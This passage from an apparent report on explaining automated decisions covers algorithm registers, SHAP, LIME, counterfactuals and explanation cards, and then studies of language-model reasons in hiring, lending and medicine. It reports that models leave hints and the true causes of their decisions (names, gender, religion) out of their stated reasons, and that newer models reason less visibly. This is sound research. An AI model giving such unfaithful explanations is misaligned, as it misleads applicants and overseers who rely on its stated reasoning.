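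Defenders of registers can reply that even a thin record gives an investigator somewhere to start. A journalist needs to know that a tool exists and who runs it before requesting documents about it. The lawyer who learned from a witness that an algorithm had cut her client's home care could have prepared her case much earlier if the state had listed it. Amnesty International UK used the British register for its 2025 report on police algorithms, and Pi and colleagues learned from the register that DARAT was on hold. Many thin records together can also reveal a pattern. Without the US inventories, outsiders could not have counted the 44 uses that left the top category.

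It is harder to find a tool that an agency changed or dropped because of the tool's entry in a register. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security retired its Hurricane Score, which could influence how strict the requirements on a person were. In 2024 the department had reported a process for contesting the outcome, but in 2025 it stated that the law ruled out an appeal. That change made the score an obvious target for scrutiny, but there is no evidence that the inventory led to its retirement.

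Registers have a better-documented effect on the officials who fill in the forms. Nieuwenhuizen found that registering a system made civil servants think about whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". It may prevent some bad decisions, but the public cannot see it happen and has to trust what officials say about it.

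Das and colleagues recommend giving every system a permanent number, keeping old answers visible and requiring a reason whenever an agency reclassifies a use. A lawyer could then find out what an agency had said about a tool when the agency decided her client's case, even if it had since rewritten the entry. These changes would not show that the agency's answers are true.

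## Feature attributions and counterfactuals: how one decision is explained

A register entry describes a tool in general, but a person it has scored usually wants to know about a single decision. Most post-hoc explanations of one decision are either feature attributions or counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, such as +0.20 for income. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as higher savings. People easily mistake an attribution for a counterfactual, and a model with two inputs is enough to show the difference.

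### A lending model with two inputs

Suppose a lender looks at two yes-or-no facts, high income (A) and high savings (B), and calculates

score = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

Each letter stands for 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. Half the population has a high income and half has high savings, and people with a high income are no more or less likely than others to have high savings. Unlike at Ruth's bank, a higher score is better, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.6.

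| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.2 | Refused |
| Low | High | 0.3 | Refused |
| High | Low | 0.5 | Refused |
| High | High | 1.0 | Approved |

The average score is 0.5. The term 0.4AB is an interaction, because it adds points only for people with both a high income and high savings. High savings therefore add 0.1 to the score of someone with a low income and 0.5 to the score of someone with a high income.

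Daniel has a high income and low savings. He scores 0.5, and the lender refuses him. Anyone can see why from the table, so readers can use his case to check what the explanation methods do.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model near one case. LIME creates many altered versions of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the versions most like the original case most heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

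L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, and L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs. The closeness weights are π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as using too many inputs.

Developers can find serious faults this way, including ones that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It was right 94 percent of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

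The result depends on how fast the weights fall with distance. If LIME gives almost no weight to the profile that differs from Daniel's in both facts, it assigns 0.3 to income and 0.5 to savings. If it counts all four profiles equally, it assigns 0.5 to income and 0.3 to savings. A technical setting therefore determines which fact looks more important. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be so irregular around a case that no simple sum matches it. They suggest measuring the mismatch and showing it to the user.

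### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to replace such choices with a principle. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. SHAP treats the inputs as the participants and divides among them the difference between one person's score and the average score.

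Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in a set S have Daniel's values and the other inputs vary as they do in the population. With n inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i, and s is the number of inputs in that set. The second bracket is the change in the average score when input i is added to the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that the total is an average over all the orders in which someone could reveal the inputs.

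Daniel's two features, income and savings, can be considered in only two orders. Before anyone knows anything about him, the best guess is the population average of 0.50. People with a high income average 0.75, and people with low savings average 0.35.

| Order | Start | After first fact | After both | Share of income | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
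| Savings first | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Average | | | | +0.20 | −0.20 |

SHAP therefore gives income +0.20 and savings −0.20. The two cancel out, because Daniel's score happens to equal the average.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this division is the only one with all three of these properties. The values add up to the difference between the person's score and the average. An input that is absent from the case gets a value of zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, the value assigned to that input does not fall. These properties are good reasons to divide the difference this way, but they don't show that the person wanted to know how to divide it.

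The number of sets doubles with each added input, so a model with twenty inputs has more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates the values. KernelSHAP does this with a weighted fit like LIME's, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposed giving people a different kind of statement, for example that an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan with £45,000. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain inputs led to the score, and that other values of those inputs would have led to a different one if everything else had stayed the same. To find one, a program searches for a profile x′ that is close to the real profile x and gets the desired score y′. It solves

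min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the new profile misses the desired score, and d is the distance between the two profiles. The program raises λ step by step, which makes missing the target more costly, until it finds a suitable profile. The proposed distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This distance measure divides the size of the change in each input k by MADₖ, the median distance of people's values from the median, so an extra £1,000 of income counts as a small change if incomes differ widely. Adding up the sizes of the changes, rather than their squares, also favours counterfactuals that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to explain.

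Daniel's explanation is "with high savings you would have been approved". A person with a low income and low savings would need to raise both, because raising only one would not bring the score to 0.6. Larger models often have several ways to reach approval. The paper recommends offering a varied set of these, chosen partly by what the person can change.

The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. The paper tested a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. The program had to find changes that would give each student an average prediction. It suggested a grade average of −1.6 for one strong student when the distance ignored the different scales of the inputs. With the distance above, it left his grade average at 3.7 and lowered his exam result from 48 to 32.4.

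For the Black students, the counterfactuals included being white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals never involved race, although the same model made their predictions. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it covers only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

### An attribution is not the effect of a change

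High savings would raise Daniel's score by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.0, but he might take the −0.20 for savings to mean that his score would rise by only 0.20, to 0.7. Either score is enough for approval, so the mistake does no harm here. If the lender required 0.8, he would wrongly conclude that saving more could not get him approved.

Part of the gap arises because SHAP compares Daniel with the average person, and half the population has high savings. Without the interaction, the score would be 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B. SHAP would then give low savings −0.05 and high savings +0.05, and the difference, 0.10, would equal the effect of the change.

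With the interaction, even this subtraction gives the wrong answer. If Daniel had high savings, the value for savings would be +0.20 instead of −0.20, a difference of 0.40, but the full change is 0.50. The other 0.10 comes from the value for his income, which would rise from +0.20 to +0.30 even though his income stayed the same.

Attributions can also suggest the wrong plan. For someone with a low income and low savings, SHAP gives income −0.20 and savings −0.10. That person may decide to raise their income first, but that alone would bring the score only to 0.5.

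Larger models can have the same problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves, including which change would earn a better decision. The result applies to moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks. They found that running the model again with different inputs can work better. One extra run would answer Daniel's question, but he needs the lender to do it.

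A counterfactual describes the effect of a change on the model's output, but in real life several inputs may change together. Someone who spends two years saving also gets older and may change jobs. The 2017 proposal does not model such connections, arguing that an accurate account of how all the inputs affect each other would be extremely hard to build and to explain to laypeople. It adds that people can also use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, where one input can be wrong without affecting the others, as when a clerk mistypes someone's income.

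### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models in their work, and 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

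The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on several kinds of data. They measured how many of the most important inputs two explanations shared, and whether the explanations ranked inputs in the same order and agreed on the direction of their effects. One test used a neural network trained on the COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants, with seven inputs such as age and number of prior crimes. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with twenty inputs. They also generally disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on a simpler statistical model.

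Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and researchers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

The methods give different results largely because they measure slightly different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for an input to be absent, which cases count as similar, and whom the method compares the person with. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct until someone has settled these choices.

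Changing only the comparison group can greatly change Daniel's explanation. If SHAP compares him with approved applicants, who all have a high income and high savings, it assigns 0 to income and −0.50 to savings. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to select the reasons that American lenders must give for a refusal. This comparison suits a refused applicant better than one with the average person, because he wants to know what separates him from the people who got the loan.

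SHAP's results also depend on how it handles related inputs. Suppose four fifths of people with a high income have high savings, and four fifths of people with a low income have low savings. When SHAP fixes Daniel's income and averages over savings, it can use the savings of the whole population or only those of people with a high income. The first option attributes +0.17 to income and −0.23 to savings, while the second attributes +0.29 and −0.35. Both versions are in use, and they give the same results only if the inputs are independent.

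Related inputs also make attributions a poor test for discrimination. If a model uses both race and postcode, SHAP may divide the credit between them and give each a modest score. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls such results technically correct but socially misleading about where the discrimination comes from.

In recent tests on credit data, explanation methods partly agreed. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but their rankings differed considerably. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. In *XALIGN* (2026), three methods broadly agreed on the effects of a loan's length and size but only partly on the effect of age. *XALIGN* suggests relying more on an explanation where the methods agree.

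Agreement between methods is weak evidence, however, because several methods can make the same mistake. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, therefore built artificial datasets for which he could calculate the right attributions. He scored each method's ranking of the inputs against the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When the inputs did not interact and each had a steady effect, SHAP scored 0.64 and LIME 0.70. When inputs interacted, SHAP fell to 0.47 and LIME to 0.23. The exact figures depend on his definition of a right attribution, which favours methods like the one he proposed, but the decline fits what happened in Daniel's case.

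Routine data preparation can change an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) grouped people's ages into bands of different widths, and in some cases this moved age by as much as 20 places in the ranking of inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the model fixed and grouped the values of one input. Depending on the test, 45 to 94 percent of cases had a large change in SHAP values but no change in the predicted class. The overall ranking of inputs hardly moved, so a report on the model as a whole would not have shown that many individual explanations had changed.

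### Explanations that suit the provider

A lender that rejects an applicant has an interest in giving an explanation that is unlikely to be challenged. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that the lender can do this without cheating. No explanation of a complex model is uniquely true, so the lender can try several methods and settings and send the result that is hardest to contest. Daniel's lender could tell him that his savings lowered his score by 0.20 points or by 0.50 points, or that income matters more than savings, and support each statement with a correct calculation.

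The EU's highest court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", but that standard does not determine which of several accurate explanations an applicant should get. A regulator could remove much of lenders' freedom to choose among them by requiring lenders to set their explanation method and comparison group in advance and use the same ones for every applicant.

SHAP and LIME explain a model by running it on artificial cases, and researchers showed in 2019 that a dishonest provider can exploit this to make the explanations misleading. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduced the attack with models that decided entirely on a protected characteristic, and the explanations showed harmless inputs as the most important. The paper also proposes a test, AXE, which always rated the correct explanation above the misleading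 ones. A regulator with access to the model might use such a test, but a refused applicant can't, because she has only her own letter.

Providers have similar discretion with counterfactuals. A lender can choose which of several counterfactuals to send, and may prefer one about savings to one about a protected characteristic.

### When an explanation is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that these problems have a deeper cause than poor methods or dishonest providers. Their theorems apply even if an honest provider calculates every explanation perfectly. They published a first version of the paper in August 2025 and a revised one, with a new definition, on 30 November 2026.

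They start from what the recipient can rule out. Let f be the lender's model, x₀ the applicant, and F the set of all models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. Once he learns his score, he can discard every model that would have given him a different one. The remaining models are

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

When he receives an explanation E, he can also discard the models that would have led to a different explanation. This leaves

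F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Now pick a random sample S of n other people. Each remaining model would give these people a list of scores. Write F_predict|S for all the lists that are possible when the applicant knows only his score, and F_explain|S for those still possible once he has the explanation. The explanation is informative if

Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

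An explanation is informative only if there is some chance of picking a group of people for whom it rules out at least one list of scores that was possible before. An applicant given an uninformative explanation knows no more about how the model treats any such group than he knew from his own score.

Daniel's SHAP explanation passes this test. Suppose he knows how common each profile is, that the model uses two yes-or-no facts, and that scores lie between 0 and 1. He can't infer anything about the other three profiles' scores from his own score of 0.5. But attributions of +0.20 and −0.20 are possible only if the model gives people with a high income and high savings a score between 0.8 and 1.0. He can conclude that high savings would get him the loan and add between 0.3 and 0.5 to his score, though he can't tell from the attribution alone where in that range the true effect lies.

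He can work this out because the model has only four profiles. Real models may have dozens of inputs, many of them numbers, and Günther and colleagues proved that the common methods become uninformative when there is no limit on how complex the model can be. Some of their results follow. An anchor is a rule such as "applicants under 30 with no savings are refused".

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
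|---|---|---|
| Gradient, the score's response to tiny changes | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |
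| Nearest possible counterfactual | | It is informative for all the models in the row above |

LIME produces a variant of the gradient, which measures how much a model's output changes with a small change in each feature. The nearest counterfactual, the profile most like the applicant's that gets a different decision, is a good explanation because it also shows that every closer profile gets the same decision as the applicant. In practice, programs search for a nearby counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

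The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on profiles that match the applicant's exactly on at least one input, such as income to the penny. If every input is continuous, randomly chosen people will almost certainly not match the applicant on any of them. A deep enough tree can put each of these people in a tiny compartment of their own and give them any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Collecting explanations from many applicants does not solve the problem, because the tree can treat each applicant in the same way.

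These theorems describe a worst case. The proof does not cover facts that people share, such as owning a home, and credit files contain many of them. The definition also requires the recipient to rule out models with certainty. If most lenders use fairly regular models, an explanation may be decent evidence, though not proof, of what would happen to similar applicants. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future research, and they accept that explanations are useful for finding bugs and exploring data.

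The test is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it reveals something about a tiny region around the applicant, even if no one can use that information. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement.

The recipient of an explanation also needs to know something about the model. An applicant could do more with a SHAP explanation if the lender told him that its model was a shallow tree, or that its decisions were stable for people like him.

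### The loan card

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, by several of the same researchers, applies this lesson by proposing the explanation card, a document that contains the explanation, the range in which it holds, and what the reader may conclude from it. The provider has to work these out, so the reader doesn't need to be an expert.

The paper describes a hypothetical 32-year-old, Ruth, whose bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older will not matter. She may also assume that the bank gives similar applicants the same advice. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. The paper gives an example of a random forest, the type of model Ruth's bank uses, in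 which moving slightly past the suggested values turns an approval back into a refusal.

The sample loan card, for an applicant without savings, addresses each assumption. It uses German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The advice to her is to open a savings account with 100 DM in it. This advice holds as long as her savings stay above that amount and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the decision. According to the card, applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

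The researchers computed this range from a single decision tree. Applicants with the same answers to a tree's questions end up in one group and get the same decision. The program finds a counterfactual and then reads off the conditions for belonging to its group. In symbols, a counterfactual x_C is stable if there are limits l and u on either side of it such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

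where t is the score needed for approval. The paper proves that a counterfactual with such a range is informative. Knowing only that still higher savings would also be enough does not make it so. The proof uses the stricter definition from the 2025 version, so the positive result also holds under the new one.

The card is much more useful than the advice to save 100 DM alone. The applicant learns that opening a checking account could undo her efforts, which she would probably not have guessed. The card doesn't explain why a bank would hold that against her, but it gives her something specific to ask about.

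### The SHAP card

The other sample card is for a doctor using a model to predict chronic heart disease. Suppose the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a patient of 43 and about zero for a patient of 53. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the younger patient if he were ten years older. As with Daniel's savings, this does not follow, because other inputs may change with age too. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise from patient to patient, but the patient's predicted risk falls when only his age goes up.

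The inference would be sound if the model were additive, meaning that its score is a sum of separate parts that each depend on one input:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + constant

Daniel's model would be additive without the term 0.4AB. Few real models are additive everywhere, but a model may come close for a limited group of patients. The paper shows how to measure how close it comes. If the model is nearly additive, the SHAP value for age should hardly vary among patients of the same age, and the same should hold for every other input. If this variance is on average at most ε for each of the d inputs, an additive model matches the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

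The card is based on the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and lists the ranges they cover, such as ages 29 to 62. For each input, a plot shows these patients' SHAP values with a line through them. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the program varies that input for each patient and keeps the other inputs fixed. The doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to how that input affects the prediction only if the dotted lines are close together.

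The sample card with narrow lines comes from a model made of 100 shallow trees. For a random forest of 100 trees with no depth limit, the paper gives an example where the lines are too far apart for the plot to be a useful guide to predictions. The range on the sample card is also weaker than the one on the loan card, whose conditions hold for every applicant who meets them. The dotted lines are based on only 50 patients, so another patient within the same ranges could fall outside them.

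### What the cards cannot repair

A card cannot make a complex model easy to explain. It may only show that the advice holds for a very small range, or that the doctor should ignore the plot. This is better than an explanation that sounds certain but misleads people, but it leaves them without a usable answer. Ruth's bank would have this problem if it tried to copy the loan card. Its forest combines many trees, so the bank would need a different way to compute the range, and that range might be too narrow to help her.

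The cards describe one version of a model, so if the bank retrains it while an applicant is saving, the advice on her card may no longer work. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in credit-scoring models, advice became outdated significantly more often for minority groups. A bank could make a commercial commitment to honour its advice for a fixed period, but the card alone does not guarantee this.

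The reader also has to trust the provider, which chooses the explanation and calculates the range. A bank could also mislead applicants with a card, although an auditor can check whether a precise range is correct. Even a correct card may not give a person grounds to challenge the decision.

The researchers have not tested the cards on users. They leave it to future studies to examine how people naturally interpret explanations and whether the cards reduce misunderstandings. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues, which found that people understood counterfactuals more easily when they covered a range of values instead of a single point. That is encouraging for the loan card. The SHAP card is harder to read because a doctor using the full version has to interpret a separate plot for every input.

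## Reasons written by language models

SHAP, LIME and explanation cards add an explanation to a model that produces only a score or a decision. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write its own explanation. An employer can give it a résumé and a job description and ask whether to interview the applicant, and why. The answer includes a paragraph of fluent reasons that the employer could copy into a rejection letter. Most applicants would find this paragraph easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but it may leave out the fact that determined the answer.

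### Why the stated reason may not be the cause

A language model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates each piece from all the text before it, including the employer's instructions, the résumé and whatever it has written so far. It might produce "no interview" in one calculation and "because she has no management experience" in later ones. The stated reason need not describe the calculation that produced the rejection. Models learn from human writing, where a lack of experience is a common reason for turning someone down, so a model is likely to give that reason whatever caused the rejection.

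Developers often have the model write its reasoning before its decision, a method known as chain of thought. The reasoning can then affect the decision, because the model calculates the decision from text that includes the reasoning. That text also includes the résumé, so the applicant's name can still affect the decision directly, or affect which of her strengths and weaknesses the model writes about.

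Asking a model about its principles reveals little about how it makes decisions. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of simulated immigration decisions, GPT-3.5 wrote that gender should not influence such decisions, yet its choices slightly favoured women. Written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how models reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* both reported in late 2026 that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

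### Changing one fact in a job application

Researchers can test stated reasons without seeing inside the model. For a hiring model, the standard test has four steps.

1. Copy a job application and change one fact. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed first names in some of their tests, for example from "Neil" to "Neila".
2. Run the model on both versions, and record the decisions and the reasons.
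3. Repeat this with many applications. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed decision may be due to chance.
4. Read the reasons in the pairs where the decision changed, and count how often they cite the fact.

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 pairs. In 50 of them only Neila gets an interview, and in 20 only Neil does. If the name had no effect, the changes should go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, measures the imbalance:

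(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9

A value this high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The woman's name raises the interview rate by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. If the reasons mention gender in only 5 of the 70 changed pairs, they usually leave out a factor that affects the model's decisions. But a rejected applicant named Neil cannot conclude that he was rejected because of his name, since some of the 50 changes in Neila's favour are probably also due to chance.

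### Hints in exam questions

Early versions of this test used exam-style questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues that pointed to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. Its researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't judge from its length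 whether an explanation is complete.

Young then ran the same kind of test on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, and a model's developer and training predicted this rate better than its size did. These rates are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses in an earlier comparison gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

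Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A rejected applicant would normally see only the final answer.

### Hiring and loans

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on more common situations than an exam question with a planted hint. The models decided whom to interview, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. A second language model proposed facts that might matter and wrote versions of the applications with those facts changed. The researchers counted a fact as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the responses where the decision had changed.

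The hiring test used 1,336 résumés paired with job descriptions. Five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names without citing race. Most of the effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. In the loan test, two models favoured formally written applications, a preference the researchers had not seen in earlier studies.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to his income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

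The test could make some models look more open than they are, because it counts a fact as mentioned even if the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and gender far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it sometimes called such facts "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If they did affect the decision, calling them irrelevant would mislead an applicant more than not mentioning them. The test can also miss a fact that nobody thinks to change, and an altered application may differ from the original in more ways than intended.

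An employer that has tested its model's interview decisions would still need to test its salary offers, because a result for one task may not carry over to another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The estimates averaged 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions, whereas the interview decisions had favoured women. Part of the salary gap came from descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which the researchers had varied along with the names.

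### Medicine

Medical researchers have also run the test in reverse, removing something the model cited and checking whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Removing one step of the stated reasoning from the question changed the answer only about 10 percent of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) covered six other models and 150 questions, and found that removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23.3 percent of the time. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited both, but its answer changed only when the heart defect was removed.

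Despite these low figures, the other 77 or 90 percent of reasons may still be true. If a patient has three signs of the same disease, a model could use all three and still reach the same diagnosis if any one of them were removed. This might also explain why Bolla and colleagues got a lower figure for correct answers (21 percent) than for wrong ones (40 percent), since easy cases often contain several clues. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards.

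Removing several pieces of evidence at once partly avoids this problem. *TRIAGE* (2026) did this for 1,000 patients, using a system that predicts medical risk and writes a rationale. Erasing more of the measurements cited in the rationale made the new predictions agree less with the original ones, while erasing the same number of measurements at random made almost no difference. This system's predictions depended on the evidence in its rationales, so the failures elsewhere are not inevitable.

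The failures were clearer when Afolabi and colleagues added a hint, a line naming a wrong answer as correct. The three models chose that answer in 74 to 85 percent of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. A doctor who types a mistaken guess into such a system could get back a medical argument for that guess and take it as a second opinion.

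### How much the reasons reveal

An explanation can be accurate but incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. Similarly, a recruiter who writes "five years of relevant experience" as a reason for choosing an applicant may also have liked the applicant's name, but the experience may still have influenced the decision. For many purposes, how much a reader learns from the reasons is therefore a more useful question than whether they are complete.

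Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model first judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then had to predict its answer for a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. If a₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and a₁ the share with it, the score is

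(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If explanations raise the share of correct predictions from 80 to 86 percent, for example, they remove 6 of the 20 errors per 100 predictions, and the score is 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its workings that an outsider could not guess.

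Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

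An applicant can therefore treat a model's reasons as some evidence of how it would handle a similar application, but they are too unreliable to prove that it ignored her race or gender. The newest models in these tests date from around the start of 2026, and the rates may differ for later models.

### Checking the reasons against the file

Like a judge's written reasons, a language model's may not describe everything that influenced the decision. An appeal court can still check whether the evidence supports the judge's reasons and whether she applied the law correctly. People can check a language model's reasons in the same way, without knowing how the model produced them.

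Suppose a rejection letter says that the applicant has two years of experience and the job requires three. She can check the first claim against her résumé and the second against the advertisement. If either is wrong, she can point out the error, whether or not it caused the rejection. A bare "no" would have given her nothing to check. The chance to find such errors is probably the main benefit of these reasons for the public, but it depends on the reasons being specific, because a claim like "other candidates were a better fit" is almost impossible to check.

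Reasons can pass this check and still hide unequal treatment. In the loan example, both applicants would have found their income and debts stated correctly, and the argument for each decision was reasonable. The unequal treatment became visible only when someone compared the two decisions, which an applicant usually can't do.

EU and US rules require a lender's explanation to match how it actually made the decision, so reasons that fit the applicant's file may not satisfy the law. Whether the decision was justified is a separate legal question from what caused it. A lender that copies a language model's paragraph into a refusal letter cannot tell from the paragraph alone whether it gives the actual reasons for the refusal.

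An organisation also needs to keep the reasons the model gave when the decision was made. Bolla and colleagues put each question to each model ten times. On average, a model gave its most common answer in 73 to 96 percent of the runs, but the lists of concepts it cited in any two runs overlapped by only 3 to 14 percent. Differences in wording may account for some of this, but an employer that generates new reasons when an applicant complains may still give her a different explanation from the one its recruiter relied on.

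### Looking inside the model

Some researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this method to hiring. They first showed that tests with simple prompts can miss discrimination. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The differences favoured Black and female candidates, although the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning contained neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias.

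To find where a model represents race, they ran it on texts about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u. How far an activation v lies along this direction indicates which group the text suggests. Karvonen and Marks then moved every activation to the midpoint b between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

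The model continues its calculation with v′, which no longer differs between the groups along this direction. The same was done for gender. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and were always below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly.

Editing a model's race direction can give people affected by its decisions evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. It can also reveal indirect influences. The models treated applicants differently if their résumés mentioned a historically Black college such as Morehouse, and editing the race direction reduced the difference, which deleting the applicant's name would not have done. An auditor could run a rejected applicant's résumé with and without the edit, and a changed decision would be a reason to investigate.

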